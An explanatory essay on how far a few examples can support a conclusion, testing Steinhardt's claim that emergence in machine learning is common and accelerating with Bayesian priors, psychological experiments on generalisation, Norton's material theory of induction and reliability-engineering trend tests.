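# Reasoning from a Small Number of Historical Examples of Emergence

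## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Some systems change in kind as they grow. A large amount of uranium, packed densely enough, produces a nuclear reaction, while a little does not. Such changes are often called emergence, and the word has spread to machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data instead of following rules written by hand. In *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt (2022) argued that emergence happens often in the field and that people should expect strange new behaviour as systems grow. He based his case mainly on four episodes. The earliest depended on the falling price of computer storage, and the latest involved small networks whose performance improved suddenly late in training.

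In an appendix he conceded that extrapolating from four data points is "pretty sketchy", and that the four might be the start of a trend or might be "cherry-picked to tell a story". So he added a prior, meaning the probabilities a person holds before considering the evidence from the cases. He looked at biology, physics, economics and computer science, found emergence very common there, and concluded that it should be the default expectation for machine learning too.

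How much can we learn from a handful of examples, and how much do our conclusions depend on the prior? People in other fields face the same difficulty. For example, those who estimate how often life arises know of only one inhabited planet.

### Emergence and phase transitions

The idea behind Steinhardt's argument comes from physics. In *More Is Different*, Philip Anderson (1972) accepted that all ordinary matter obeys the same simple laws, but denied that this lets us reconstruct the universe from them. He claimed that entirely new properties appear at each level of complexity, and that understanding them takes research as fundamental as any other.

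One of his illustrations is a series of molecules. Ammonia is a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the apex and three hydrogen atoms at the base. The nitrogen passes through the triangle of hydrogens and back about 30 billion times a second, turning the pyramid inside out. Hydrogen phosphide has the same shape but is twice as heavy, and it inverts a tenth as often. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier still, and nobody had seen it invert at a measurable rate. A sugar molecule from a living organism, with about 40 atoms, never inverts. The same underlying laws apply to all these molecules, yet a description that treats the two orientations as interchangeable works for ammonia and fails for sugar.

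Anderson did not use the word "emergence" in the essay, but later readers applied it to his argument. Chandra, Coleman and Yu (2025), in the biographical memoir *Philip Warren Anderson*, summarise his thesis as the claim that nobody can deduce collective emergent phenomena from the fundamental parts of a system. Steinhardt used a weaker definition in *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, a commentary of October 2021. He took emergence to be the idea that qualitative changes in behaviour arise from varying a quantitative parameter. The change does not have to be surprising or impossible to derive, and one of his examples was ice melting as the temperature rises, which anyone can predict. He preferred this definition to the one in the paper he was answering, by Bommasani and colleagues, who called behaviour emergent when a system's makers induce it implicitly rather than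 construct it explicitly.

In the 2022 post he tied the parameter to scale, defining *emergence* as a qualitative change that arises from a quantitative increase in scale, and a *phase transition* as emergence in which the change is sharp. His example of a sharp change is uranium, and his example of a gradual one is the specialization of labour. In small populations nearly everyone has to farm or hunt, whereas larger and denser communities produce enough food for many people to do something else, and no particular population size marks the switch. (Physicists use "phase transition" more strictly. Anderson had in mind mathematically sharp changes, which strictly occur only in the limit of infinitely many particles.) A weakness of the definition is that two careful people may disagree about whether a change is qualitative.

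### Three claims that need different evidence

Steinhardt's argument mixes three claims. The *existence claim* is that emergence can happen in machine learning. The *rate claim* is about how often it happens. The *trend claim* is about whether that rate is changing, and Steinhardt wrote that emergent behaviour "is becoming more and more common".

Suppose a commuter returns to the station and finds her bicycle gone and the lock cut. That one theft proves that a locked bicycle can be stolen from that station, however many others are left untouched. She learns much less about the risk to other bicycles. To estimate that risk, she would need to know how many people had left bicycles there and ridden them home again, and she doesn't know whether it was twelve or five hundred. To find out whether theft is rising, she would also need counts of thefts and parked bicycles from at least two periods,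 collected the same way each time. If her neighbours started an online group for reporting thefts last spring, more thefts will be reported in recent months even if the rate of theft hasn't changed.

One theft rules out a theft rate of zero and is some evidence against very low rates. Working out how strong that evidence is takes a little probability theory.

### From prior odds to a rule for the next case

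Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change the odds between two hypotheses. In its odds form,

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid E)}{P(H_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)}$$

where E is the evidence and H₁ and H₂ are the hypotheses. The first fraction on the right is the prior odds. The second is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. Multiplying them gives the odds after the evidence.

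*A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (Laplace, 1902), the English translation of a book published in 1814, gives a small example. An urn holds two balls, each either white or black. Someone draws a ball, puts it back, draws again, and gets white both times. Either both balls are white or only one is. If both are white, two white draws were certain; if only one is, they had a probability of 1/4. The likelihood ratio is therefore 4. Laplace treated the two possibilities as equally probable at the start, so the odds become 4 to 1 and the probability that both balls are white is 4/5. The probability that a third draw is white is the average over the two possibilities, weighted by their probabilities, which is 4/5 × 1 + 1/5 × 1/2, or 9/10.

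The starting odds matter a good deal. If someone had coloured each ball by tossing a fair coin, an urn with one white ball would have been twice as probable before the draws as an urn with two. The odds that both balls are white would then be 2 to 1 after the same draws, a probability of 2/3 instead of 4/5.

Steinhardt reported that forming his prior from other sciences moved his views about as much as the four episodes combined. In terms of odds, the two bodies of evidence had roughly equal likelihood ratios for him. If each ratio were 3 and neither body of evidence repeated part of the other, together they would move a person from even odds to 9 to 1. "Prior" is also a relative term. Facts about biology are evidence to someone who has not yet considered them, and become part of the prior once that person turns to machine learning.

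An urn with two balls allows only a few proportions of white, but the share of cases in which growth brings emergence could lie anywhere between zero and one. A prior for that share therefore has to spread over the whole interval. The Beta distribution, which has two positive parameters, a and b, is a convenient choice. The weight it gives to a proportion θ is proportional to θ^(a−1) × (1−θ)^(b−1), and its mean is a/(a+b). For a given θ, the probability of then seeing s successes and f failures is proportional to θ^s × (1−θ)^f. Multiplying the two expressions adds the exponents, so Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a+s, b+f). *Beta Distributions* (2014), a set of MIT course notes, shows the same result. In effect, a and b act like successes and failures counted before the new data arrived.

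With a = b = 1 the distribution is flat, so every proportion is equally probable at the start. After s successes and f failures, the mean of the updated distribution is (s+1)/(s+f+2). This is the *rule of succession*. Laplace stated it for an unbroken run, where an event that has happened n times in a row has a probability of (n+1)/(n+2) of happening next time. Four successes in four trials give 5/6, or about 83%. The updated distribution, Beta(5, 1), also leaves a probability of only 1/32 that the true proportion is below one half, which is a lot of confidence to draw from four observations.

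Much of it comes from the flat prior. The same four successes lead elsewhere when a person starts from other views:

| Prior | Mean before | Distribution after four successes | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 | Beta(5, 1) | 0.83 |
| Beta(1, 9) | 0.10 | Beta(5, 9) | 0.36 |
| Beta(10, 90) | 0.10 | Beta(14, 90) | 0.13 |

The priors in the lower two rows have the same mean, but Beta(1, 9) is equivalent to ten earlier observations and Beta(10, 90) to a hundred. New data therefore change the first quickly and the second very little.

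Knowledge of a mechanism can outweigh a count of past cases, and Laplace knew that his rule suits only someone who has nothing but the count. Assuming that the sun had risen every day for five thousand years of recorded history, he used the rule to calculate odds of 1,826,214 to one that it would rise the next day. He added that the odds are far greater for anyone who understands what regulates the days and seasons.

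### Why the answer for the four episodes is not 5/6

Applying the rule to Steinhardt's list requires knowing what counts as a trial and how many trials failed, and nobody has said either. A trial might be a tenfold increase in computing power, a year of research, each new model that a laboratory trains, or each separate task on which somebody tests a model. If the four episodes, all of which showed emergence, were the only trials, the rule would give a probability of 5/6 that the next increase in scale brings emergence too. If there were also four failures, it would give 5/10. With 16 failures it would give 5/22, about 23%, and with 96 it would give 5/102, about 5%.

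The examples lack a *denominator*, which is the set of all cases in which someone could have found emergence, including those where it was absent. A denominator is needed to calculate a *base rate*, the share of a class of cases in which something happened. The *reference class* is the set of cases that a person chooses as similar enough to supply a base rate. Steinhardt chose a wider reference class than machine learning alone when he turned to biology and physics. Anderson had been wary of that kind of comparison. He allowed that there may be no useful parallel between how complexity appears in the simplest physical and chemical systems and how it appears in living things and cultures.

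A *selection effect* is a distortion that arises when the way people find examples depends on what the examples show. Steinhardt was collecting instances of emergence, so all four of his examples were guaranteed to show it, and a scale-up that brought only steady improvement could not have made the list. He acknowledged in a footnote that the list was "probably subject to selection bias and recency effects". This doesn't undermine the existence claim, since a real instance is real however someone found it, but it badly weakens the rate claim. If a diligent search would have turned up four good examples whether emergence is common or rare, the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is close to 1, and finding them should barely change anyone's estimate of the rate.

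Even with a full count of failures, we would still need to check whether the cases are *exchangeable*. Cases are exchangeable when nothing known in advance tells them apart, so their order and labels carry no information. Repeated throws of one coin are exchangeable. But Laplace concluded that if the players in a game change the coin at every throw, past throws don't help predict future ones. Steinhardt's episodes are more like throws of different coins than of one, since the fall in the price of storage affected a whole field over many years, while the late leap in training happened inside single networks.

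The rate claim and the trend claim also rest on incompatible assumptions about exchangeability. The rule of succession assumes that the date of a case makes no difference. Anyone who believes that emergence is becoming more frequent rejects that assumption, so they cannot also infer a constant rate from the same list. They need a model in which the chance of emergence changes over time. That model has at least two unknown quantities, a starting level and a speed of change, and there are only four selected cases from which to estimate them.

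## When one example is enough: an experiment with one, three and twenty samples

The rule of succession gives 5/6 after any four successes in four trials, whatever the trials were. People don't reason that way, and often they are right not to. The English philosopher John Stuart Mill gave the classic examples in *A System of Logic* (1843). When a chemist announces the properties of a new substance, we accept that they hold for every sample, even if he examined only one. If we have doubts, they are about whether he did the experiment properly. By contrast, even if every crow on record were black, we would believe a reliable witness who said he had caught a grey one in some unexplored region. Mill asked, "Why is a single instance, in some cases, sufficient for a complete induction", when in others a vast number of agreeing instances proves so little? He wrote that whoever could answer that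 had solved the problem of induction.

The better-supported of two generalisations can even be the false one. Europeans had seen only white swans for some three thousand years and wrongly concluded that all swans are white. They had slightly weaker evidence that no people have heads below their shoulders, since the Roman naturalist Pliny had reported such people, but that conclusion was sound. Mill wrote that most people would find it more credible that birds vary in colour than that men vary in the position of their heads. He thought they were right, but that nobody could explain why without going more deeply than usual into the theory of induction.

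### Shreebles, Barratos and floridium

Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues (1983), in *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning*, quoted Mill's question and argued that much of the answer lies in beliefs about variability. If we think things of a certain kind are all alike in some respect, we can generalize from one of them to the rest. To test whether ordinary people reason this way, the psychologists asked 46 University of Michigan students, few of whom had taken a statistics course, to imagine exploring a little-known Pacific island.

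The students read about a blue bird called a shreeble that nested in a eucalyptus tree, and about an obese, brown-skinned man from the Barratos tribe. They also read about a rare element, floridium, that burned with a green flame and conducted electricity. For each property, they guessed what percentage of all shreebles, male Barratos or floridium samples would share it, and gave a reason. Some questionnaires described one bird, man or sample, and others described three or twenty, all with the same property.

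Even students who had read about only one case most often answered 100% for both properties of floridium and for the skin colour of the Barratos. Students who had read about twenty obese men or twenty blue shreebles gave lower estimates than students who had read about one piece of floridium. Sample size clearly affected the estimates for obesity (p < .001, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large less than once in a thousand times). Its weaker effect on the estimates for shreeble colour could have been due to chance (p = .11).

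The students' reasons fit their estimates. This table shows how many students explained their guess by saying that the group was uniform in that respect, and how many by saying that it varied. The others gave neither reason, and often just restated their guess.

| Property | Said the group was uniform | Said the group varied |
|---|---|---|
| Floridium conducts electricity | 31 | 8 |
| Floridium burns green | 31 | 6 |
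| Barratos are brown | 31 | 8 |
| Shreebles nest in eucalyptus | 8 | 19 |
| Shreebles are blue | 6 | 22 |
| Barratos are obese | 5 | 31 |

Students also disagreed about how much the same property varied, and their estimates differed accordingly. The five who thought the Barratos were uniform in weight expected 79% of them to be obese, while the 31 who expected variation estimated 53%. Ten students complained that a sample was too small to judge from, nine of them about obesity or the shreebles.

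The 46 students were split among three versions of the questionnaire, so each version had only about fifteen readers, and the finer differences between properties deserve little weight. The experiment also shows only that the students were consistent, not that their beliefs about uniformity were accurate, and a second experiment gives some reason to doubt that they were. Nisbett and colleagues showed 115 Michigan students a film of one man making a simple choice, such as whether to listen to rock or classical music, and asked how many of a hundred others had chosen the same. The students generalised somewhat more readily when they believed the man attended Ohio State University than when they believed he attended their own, although the difference was only marginally significant. An earlier experiment by Quattrone and Jones at Princeton and Rutgers had found the same pattern. People know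 how much their own group varies, but another group can look uniform simply because they have seldom met it. Someone who collects examples of emergence from sciences they know only from outside could make the same mistake.

How a sample was chosen also affects how much people trust it. In a third study, students advised a school-leaver who had spent a day at each of two colleges and whose impressions contradicted those of his friends there. When the students were told only that he had visited, 74% advised him to follow his own impressions. When they were also told that he had picked his classes and activities by dropping a pencil blindly on a list, only 56% did. Picking at random made his evidence better, but it also reminded the students that his sample was small, a reminder that is missing from a list of striking episodes in the history of a field.

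### The same contrast in numbers

The Beta distributions of the previous section can express beliefs about how much the members of a class resemble one another. For example, three people could all start with an expected share of one half and differ only in how alike they think the members are.

| Prior | Belief about the class | After 1 matching case | After 4 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.05, 0.05) | Nearly all have the property, or nearly none | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
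| Beta(1, 1) | Any share is equally probable | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Beta(5, 5) | The class is probably mixed | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.83 |

Each figure is the expected share of the class that has the property, which is also the probability that the next case has it. Someone with the prior in the top row learns more from one case than someone with the prior in the bottom row learns from twenty.

A stricter version of the top row shows why. Suppose either every member of the class has the property or none does, with equal probability. Observing one member with the property rules out "none", so a second matching case adds no information. Beta(0.05, 0.05) is a softened version of this belief. It puts about 80% of its probability on shares below 1% or above 99%, and a single matching case nearly eliminates the shares close to zero. Beta(5, 5) puts most of its probability on shares near the middle.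 A matching case is about equally likely under all of those shares, so seeing one does little to distinguish between them.

Each of these priors gives equal weight to having and lacking the property, so the figure in the one-case column is also the probability, before anyone examines a case, that two randomly chosen members of the class will either both have the property or both lack it. Someone who uses the top row is therefore assuming a 95% chance that any two cases match.

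That bet also changes how much selection weakens the evidence. Suppose somebody searches a hundred cases for an example and reports only that there was at least one. Under the lower two priors, this report barely changes the expected share, which stays at about 0.50. Under Beta(0.05, 0.05), the expected share rises to 0.82, because even a hand-picked example rules out a share of zero, which was the main alternative to "nearly all".

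So Steinhardt's four episodes, if treated as four fair trials, could justify an expected rate of 0.99, 0.83 or 0.64. One person may find them overwhelming evidence and another may find them weak evidence only because they disagree about whether cases of growth in scale are alike. The two may still agree about every episode and about the average rate they expected beforehand.

### Where beliefs about homogeneity come from

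The priors in the table aren't always arbitrary, because people can sometimes learn which one to use. The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated this in 1955 with bags of marbles. Someone empties several bags from a stack and finds that each holds either only black marbles or only white ones. She then draws one black marble from a new bag. She can reasonably conclude that the whole bag is black, because she has learned from the earlier bags that each bag in the stack has a single colour. Goodman called this more general belief an *overhypothesis*.

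Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, turned the example into mathematics. Each bag i has its own share of black marbles, θᵢ, and the shares vary from bag to bag according to

$$\theta_i \sim \mathrm{Beta}\big(\alpha\beta,\ \alpha(1-\beta)\big)$$

Here β is the average share of black across the whole stack, and α describes how mixed the individual bags are. When α is small, nearly every bag is close to all black or all white, and when it is large, every bag resembles the average. The three priors in the table all have β = 1/2, with α equal to 0.1, 2 and 10. The model starts with a broad prior over α and estimates it from the bags already opened, along with the contents of each bag, rather than fixing α in advance. A model that estimates individual cases and the spread between them together is called *hierarchical*.

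They then applied the model to the Barratos, with tribes in place of bags, and gave it data on twenty invented tribes of twenty people each. In half the tribes everyone was brown and in half everyone was white, while obesity rates ran from 10% to 40%. Given one brown, obese member of a new tribe, the model predicted that 99% of that tribe would be brown, but it predicted that most would be obese only after many more obese members. A simpler model with α fixed at 1 could not learn from the earlier tribes and predicted 75% for both properties. The hierarchical model reproduced the general pattern of the Michigan students' answers. Because the researchers made up the earlier tribes, this result shows how experience could produce such beliefs, but not where the students got theirs.

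More direct evidence comes from small children. In an experiment that Kemp and colleagues used as a test case, Smith and colleagues taught 17-month-olds invented names for four kinds of object, using two examples of each kind that had the same shape but differed in colour, texture and size. Eight weeks later, they showed the children an object of an unfamiliar kind and asked them to pick another of the same kind from three others. The children chose the one with the same shape 70% of the time, and 65% in a repeat of the experiment. Children of that age don't normally favour shape when they meet a new kind of object, so eight examples had been enough to teach them to do so.

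The arrangement of the examples mattered as well as their number. Kemp and colleagues gave their model 64 marbles from single-coloured bags, divided in different ways. From 32 marbles in each of two bags, the model learned a great deal about those two bags but little about bags in general. From one marble in each of 64 bags, it learned nothing about whether bags are uniform, because that requires comparing marbles from the same bag. It learned the most from two marbles in each of 32 bags. We need at least two cases from each of many kinds to learn whether one case can represent its kind.

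Steinhardt's list does badly by this standard. If the four episodes are all of one kind, they are like four marbles from a single bag, and we can learn little from them about other bags. If each is of a different kind, they are like one marble from each of four bags, and we can't learn from them how much each kind varies.

### Norton's objection to a universal rule

The philosopher of science John Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, returned to Mill's question with two inferences of the same form. Some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, so all bismuth does. Some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all wax does. The first inference is so safe that chemistry textbooks rely on ones like it, but the second is weak because "wax" is a general name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons.

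Norton argued that limiting the general rule to uniform classes would not repair it, because the restriction is circular. No class is uniform in every respect, and unless we mention particular facts about bismuth and wax, "uniform" just means "such that the rule works". In his view, no universal rule of induction exists, and the inference about bismuth is justified because samples of a chemical element generally share their physical properties. He wrote "generally" because some elements, such as sulfur, come in several forms with different melting points. Because such facts hold only within particular domains, he concluded that all induction is local. Mill had made a similar point in a footnote, allowing that an induction about the planets needs regularity only among the planets, even if the weather is pure chance.

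On this account, people can strengthen an inference without collecting another sample. Before modern chemistry developed in the late eighteenth century, it was hard to know which properties of one sample other samples of the same substance would share. Once chemists could distinguish elements and compounds from mixtures, they could draw much firmer conclusions from the samples they already had.

A Bayesian can reply that the fact about elements is an overhypothesis. Chemists learned it by testing several samples of each of many elements, just as someone learns about bags by drawing more than one marble from each. Stuart Russell (1986), in *Preliminary Steps Toward the Automation of Induction*, drew a similar distinction between direct evidence (instances) and indirect evidence (higher-level regularities in the world). The overhypothesis reply also answers the charge of circularity, since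 α has a definite meaning and other bags provide evidence about it. The model can accommodate sulfur because it treats uniformity as a matter of degree, so an occasional exception raises α a little without destroying the inference.

Norton accepted part of this in 2003. He thought Bayesian reasoning was the most general system available, but only because it implies so little until someone supplies the probabilities. Whether a white swan supports the claim that all swans are white depends on how probable a white swan would be if the claim were false, and we need facts about swans to determine that. Each set of such probabilities, he wrote, gives a "mini-inductive logic" suited to one domain. In his later book, *The Material Theory of Induction*, he complained that the choice of these numbers affects the result more than the theorems do. The table of three priors supports his complaint, since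 the same four cases give 0.99 under one prior and 0.64 under another.

A hierarchical model moves the choice of prior up a level but doesn't remove it. Kemp and colleagues conceded that someone must still supply the prior at the top, and that any account of induction needs some initial knowledge. They hoped to make that prior so simple that nobody would object to it.

Philosophers still disagree about what to do when the relevant facts are missing. Many Bayesians would start from a flat prior and let the data correct it. Norton holds that nobody is entitled to a probability until background facts warrant one, and that a precise figure obtained without them reflects our own assumptions and not the world. By that standard, the answer of 5/6 for Steinhardt's episodes is spurious even before we ask whether failures are missing from the sample. Norton seems right about that figure. But anyone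 who has to plan for the next generation of systems will act on some expectation anyway, and writing down two or three priors at least shows how much of the answer comes from each. Both sides would ask someone who generalises from four cases to explain what makes the next case like them.

### Is emergence like floridium or like obesity?

When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons, which can split other nuclei. The reaction can't sustain itself in a small lump because too many neutrons escape through the surface, but it can in a large enough lump of suitable material. As with floridium, anyone who understands this needs at most one demonstration to expect the same critical mass for every other lump with the same composition, shape and surroundings.

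Emergence in general is a looser category than wax, since different waxes are at least all mixtures of similar chemicals. The definition used here picks out cases by what happened as something grew, not why it happened. It covers a lump of uranium, a town in which people can give up farming, and a neural network that improves suddenly late in training. Nothing we know about neutrons helps us predict what the town or the network will do. To generalise from "growth brought a qualitative change in these four cases" to "growth brings qualitative changes" is therefore to make an inference about a mixed class. The lower rows of the table suit that inference better than the top one, and in those rows hand-picked examples have almost no effect.

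This verdict depends on how broadly we define the class. Suppose researchers train one kind of network on one kind of task several times, from different random starting points, and it improves suddenly every time. A single run might then be good evidence about the next run of the same kind. But we could not conclude that a larger network trained on different data would also improve suddenly, unless someone found a mechanism common to both.

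Whether a few examples are enough also depends on which property we want to project. The students drew very different conclusions about skin colour and weight from the same Barratos man, because skin colour varies less within a tribe than weight does. Likewise, almost every large increase in scale might bring some qualitative change, while the kind of change and the size at which it comes vary enormously. A few examples could then support the vague prediction that some change will come quite well, and the specific predictions hardly at all. Steinhardt's main claim is vague in this way, so a few examples can support it better, but later events can also more easily seem to fit it. Someone would still have to show that increases in scale really are alike in bringing qualitative change, and four episodes with different causes can't show that by themselves. Finding that they share a mechanism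 would strengthen the inference more than adding a fifth episode chosen in the same way.

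## Four shifts in machine learning, read as a trend

Steinhardt based his trend claim on the dates of the four episodes, which came closer and closer together.

### The four episodes

The earliest shift, which Steinhardt dated to around 1995, was the rise of learning from data as a practical way to build AI. The mathematician Warren Weaver suggested using statistics to translate between languages in 1949, but IBM published its first statistical translation model only in 1988. IBM's researchers blamed the delay on weak computers and a shortage of machine-readable text. Steinhardt linked it to the price of storage. In 2021 dollars, a gigabyte cost over $100,000 in 1981 and about $9,000 in 1990. IBM's model learned from 2.87 million sentences of parliamentary debate, which would have been difficult to use before the 1980s. Even MNIST, a small collection of handwritten digits published in 1998,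 would have needed $4,000 of hardware in 1981, compared with a few dollars' worth when it was published.

Around 2015, the field shifted to deep neural networks, which pass data through many layers of simple units. They do worse than simpler methods when data and computing power are scarce, but far better when both are plentiful. In machine translation, engineers had built systems that translated phrase by phrase, using features they designed by hand. They replaced these with networks that learned their own features, and later with large general-purpose models that needed only a little extra training for translation. This made most of the work on phrase-based systems obsolete.

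The 2020 shift was few-shot learning, in which a language model performs a task after seeing a few examples of it in its prompt. OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 could do this without being explicitly trained to. Among the GPT-3 models, as model size increased from 100 million to 400 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), translation scores rose from about 5 to 25 on BLEU, which measures similarity to human translations. The GPT-2 models improved less steeply, so the size at which the ability appears depends on the training data and other factors.

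The 2021 episode, grokking, happened inside single networks. Power and colleagues trained small networks on computer-generated logic and arithmetic puzzles. After 1,000 training steps, the networks solved all the puzzles they had trained on but almost none of the others. After about 100,000 steps, their accuracy on unfamiliar puzzles suddenly began to rise, and by a million steps it was nearly perfect.

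From these dates Steinhardt concluded that "we should expect future trends to break more and more often". He was partly teasing engineers who forecast by extending past trends, because if they extended this one, they would have to predict that their method will fail more often. But he also stated the trend as a fact, and in a footnote he offered to bet any reader that there would be more phase transitions.

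### Three shrinking gaps

Steinhardt did no calculations with his dates. The results that follow are new sums, which put his dates into standard formulas.

The gaps between the episodes are 20, 5 and 1 years. If episodes arrive at a constant rate, no gap is more likely to be long than another, so all six possible orders of the three gaps are equally likely. Only one order runs from longest to shortest, so a constant rate would produce shrinking gaps one time in six.

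Engineers use a version of this argument to test whether a machine is wearing out. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, part of a statistics handbook from the US standards institute, calls it the reverse arrangement test. An engineer counts how often a later wait between repairs is longer than an earlier one, including the wait before the first repair. A very low count suggests deterioration. If we count from 1950, the waits before Steinhardt's four shifts are 45, 20, 5 and 1 years. If the order were random, the chance that each wait would be shorter than the last is 1 in 24, or about 4%. That is below the 5% threshold many researchers use. The handbook's table gives no value at the 1% level for four repairs, because even the most extreme order is too likely to occur by chance. NIST warns that it is hard to get significant results from few repairs.

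### Laplace's trend test

The order of the gaps leaves out their size. Gaps of 9, 8 and 7 years would pass the same test as gaps of 20, 5 and 1. Laplace's trend test, which bears the name of the man behind the rule of succession, uses the dates themselves. Lindqvist (2014), in *Trend testing for NHPP*, a set of lecture slides, derives it in a few lines. If a fixed number of events arrive independently at a constant rate, each is equally likely to fall anywhere in the period of observation, so on average they fall at its midpoint. The statistic compares their actual dates with that midpoint:

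$$U = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(t_i - T/2\right)}{T\sqrt{n/12}}$$

Here T is the length of the period, n is the number of events, and each tᵢ is the time from the start to one event. If the rate is constant, U roughly follows the standard bell curve, centred on zero. *TTT-based tests for trend in repairable systems data* (Kvaløy and Lindqvist, 1998) gives a rule of thumb that three events are enough for this approximation.

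With a clock that runs from 1950 to January 2022, when Steinhardt published, T is 72 and the episodes fall at years 45, 65, 70 and 71. Their average is 62.75, far beyond the midpoint of 36. U comes to about 2.6, and the one-sided p is about 0.005. A constant rate would bunch four episodes this late only about once in 200 tries. (The exact probability, without the bell curve, is nearer 0.003.)

The same list gives odds of one in six or one in 200, depending on the test. Part of the difference arises because Laplace's test uses the lengths of the gaps, which are very unequal, as well as the 45 years before the earliest episode and the stopping point in January 2022. The rest arises because Laplace's test assumes that the events arrive independently of one another, while the argument from order needs only gaps that are exchangeable. Kvaløy and Lindqvist warn that Laplace's test can be strongly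 misleading when the events don't follow its assumed model. If episodes tend to come in bursts, perhaps because one success attracts money and researchers who soon produce another, a burst that happens to fall at the end of the period will look like a rising rate even if bursts are no more frequent than before.

Someone also has to choose when the clock starts and stops, and the result depends on that choice.

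| Clock starts | Clock stops | Episodes counted | U | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | January 2022 | 4 | 2.57 | 0.005 |
| 1980 | January 2022 | 4 | 1.94 | 0.03 |
| 1990 | January 2022 | 4 | 1.46 | 0.07 |
| Just after the 1995 episode | January 2022 | 3 | 2.26 | 0.01 |
| 1950 | At the 2021 episode | 3 | 2.07 | 0.02 |
| Just after the 1995 episode | At the 2021 episode | 2 | 1.79 | 0.04 |

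An early start date strengthens the evidence for a trend by adding years without episodes. Starting in 1950 is reasonable, since people were discussing machine learning by then, but the years up to 1995 count as evidence only if no episodes occurred in them. Steinhardt didn't report searching those years. Moving the start from 1990 to just after the 1995 episode also strengthens the evidence, lowering p from 0.07 to 0.01, because it removes an early episode that counts against a rising rate.

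The stopping point matters because it determines whether the last episode counts as evidence. It counts like any other if the period ends on a date fixed in advance. But if the period ends because an event occurred, that event's position carries no information, and the formula uses only the events before it. A person may well decide to write about emergence because a striking example has just appeared. Steinhardt didn't say whether grokking prompted his post, but if it did, the versions that stop in 2021 are the right ones.

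The dates are uncertain too, but the pattern holds under reasonable changes to them. When Steinhardt dated the four episodes, he called them all phase transitions, a term he had reserved for sharp changes, but the fall in storage prices took more than a decade. One could instead date the episodes by IBM's 1988 model, AlexNet (the image-recognition network that made deep learning famous in 2012), GPT-2 in 2019 and the grokking result of 2021. The gaps still shrink, from 24 years to 7 to 2, and the full Laplace test gives a p-value of about 0.01.

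Every p-value in the table should also be doubled, because the tests are one-sided. NIST reserves one-sided tests for people who expected a trend in that direction before they looked at the data. Steinhardt's readers saw the trend and the list at the same time, so the appropriate test is two-sided, which would also have counted a slowdown as a finding.

After all this, the dates still fit a constant rate poorly. If they were a complete and fair record of independent episodes, they would be decent evidence that the rate had risen.

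### A forecast for the next five years

Even a reader who accepts that the rate has risen needs to know how fast. Reliability engineers often use a power-law model, in which the expected number of events by time t is

$$M(t) = a\,t^{\beta}$$

The rate is constant if β = 1 and keeps rising if β is above 1. The best-fitting β is the number of events, n, divided by the sum of ln(T/tᵢ). For Steinhardt's dates, with time measured from 1950 to January 2022, that is 4/0.614, or about 6.5. This method tends to overestimate β in small samples. NIST's *Power law (Duane) model* recommends a corrected version that replaces n with n − 1, which gives 4.9.

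A correction of that size is small compared with the uncertainty in β. The formula in ReliaWiki's *Crow-AMSAA Confidence Bounds*, a reference page for reliability engineers, gives a 95% interval for β of about 1.8 to 14, so the four dates are compatible with either value. Doubling the elapsed time would multiply the expected total of episodes by about three and a half if β is 1.8, and by more than 16,000 if β is 14.

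The central estimate of β, 6.5, implies about two more episodes in the five years after January 2022, and the ends of the interval imply about half an episode and about six. A constant rate of four episodes in 72 years would imply 0.3. Chance adds further uncertainty. Even if β were exactly 6.5 and the model were right, there would be about an 11% chance of no episodes in those five years and about a 7% chance of five or more.

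Starting the observation period in 1980 lowers the estimate of β to 3.1, with an interval from 0.85 to 6.8 that includes a constant rate. The forecast for the next five years hardly changes, at about 1.7 episodes. This stability gives some support to the short-range forecast, but not to a claim of steep acceleration, because the exponent depends so much on the starting year.

None of this shows that a rising rate would keep rising. Kvaløy and Lindqvist repeat a warning from earlier reliability researchers that people observe a process for only a limited time, so what looks like a steady increase may be part of a slow oscillation.

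### Fading memory

In January 2022 the episodes were 27, 7, 2 and 1 years old. Most of them were recent, but people also remember recent events better than older ones. So perhaps emergence has been happening at a constant rate, and people have forgotten most of the older cases.

A simple model shows that this could be enough. Suppose one notable episode has occurred every year since 1950, and the chance that a writer in January 2022 lists it is one divided by its age in years. The writer is then certain to list the 2021 episode and has a 10% chance of listing the 2012 one. On average, the list will contain about five episodes, with 1.5 from the last two years, 1.4 from the eight years before those, and 1.9 from before 2012. Steinhardt listed two episodes from the first of these periods and one from each of the other two.

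Given that there are four episodes, the fitted power law, which represents acceleration, makes Steinhardt's dates about 70 times as probable as a constant rate with perfect memory does, and the forgetting model makes them about 130 times as probable. The dates therefore favor forgetting over acceleration by a factor of less than 2, which is almost no evidence either way. Both models had an unfair advantage, since one had its exponent fitted to the dates and the other had its formula chosen with the dates in view. Even so, the dates count strongly against a constant rate with perfect memory. They can't settle whether the rate increased or people forgot earlier episodes.

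The gaps also shrink toward the present in longer lists, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil's chart of major turning points in evolution and human history. According to *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, these turning points lie along a curve whose equation reaches infinity at a definite date. A similar extrapolation from Steinhardt's gaps, each between a quarter and a fifth of the one before, would put infinitely many episodes within four months of grokking. Steinhardt did not propose this extrapolation, but its absurd result shows how little can be inferred from a run of shrinking gaps.

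A 2006 blog post, *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts*, argued that such curves appear automatically when people end their timeline at the present and choose events back from there. Another way to test a trend is to check its forecasts. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, an update of a 2002 article, Modis calculated that an exponential trend would have brought new "cosmic" milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018. He saw none. But he had a stake in the result, having forecast in 2002 that change would soon slow down, and Steinhardt's list includes a shift at about 2015. Without a rule for what counts as a milestone, honest people can disagree about whether the forecast failed.

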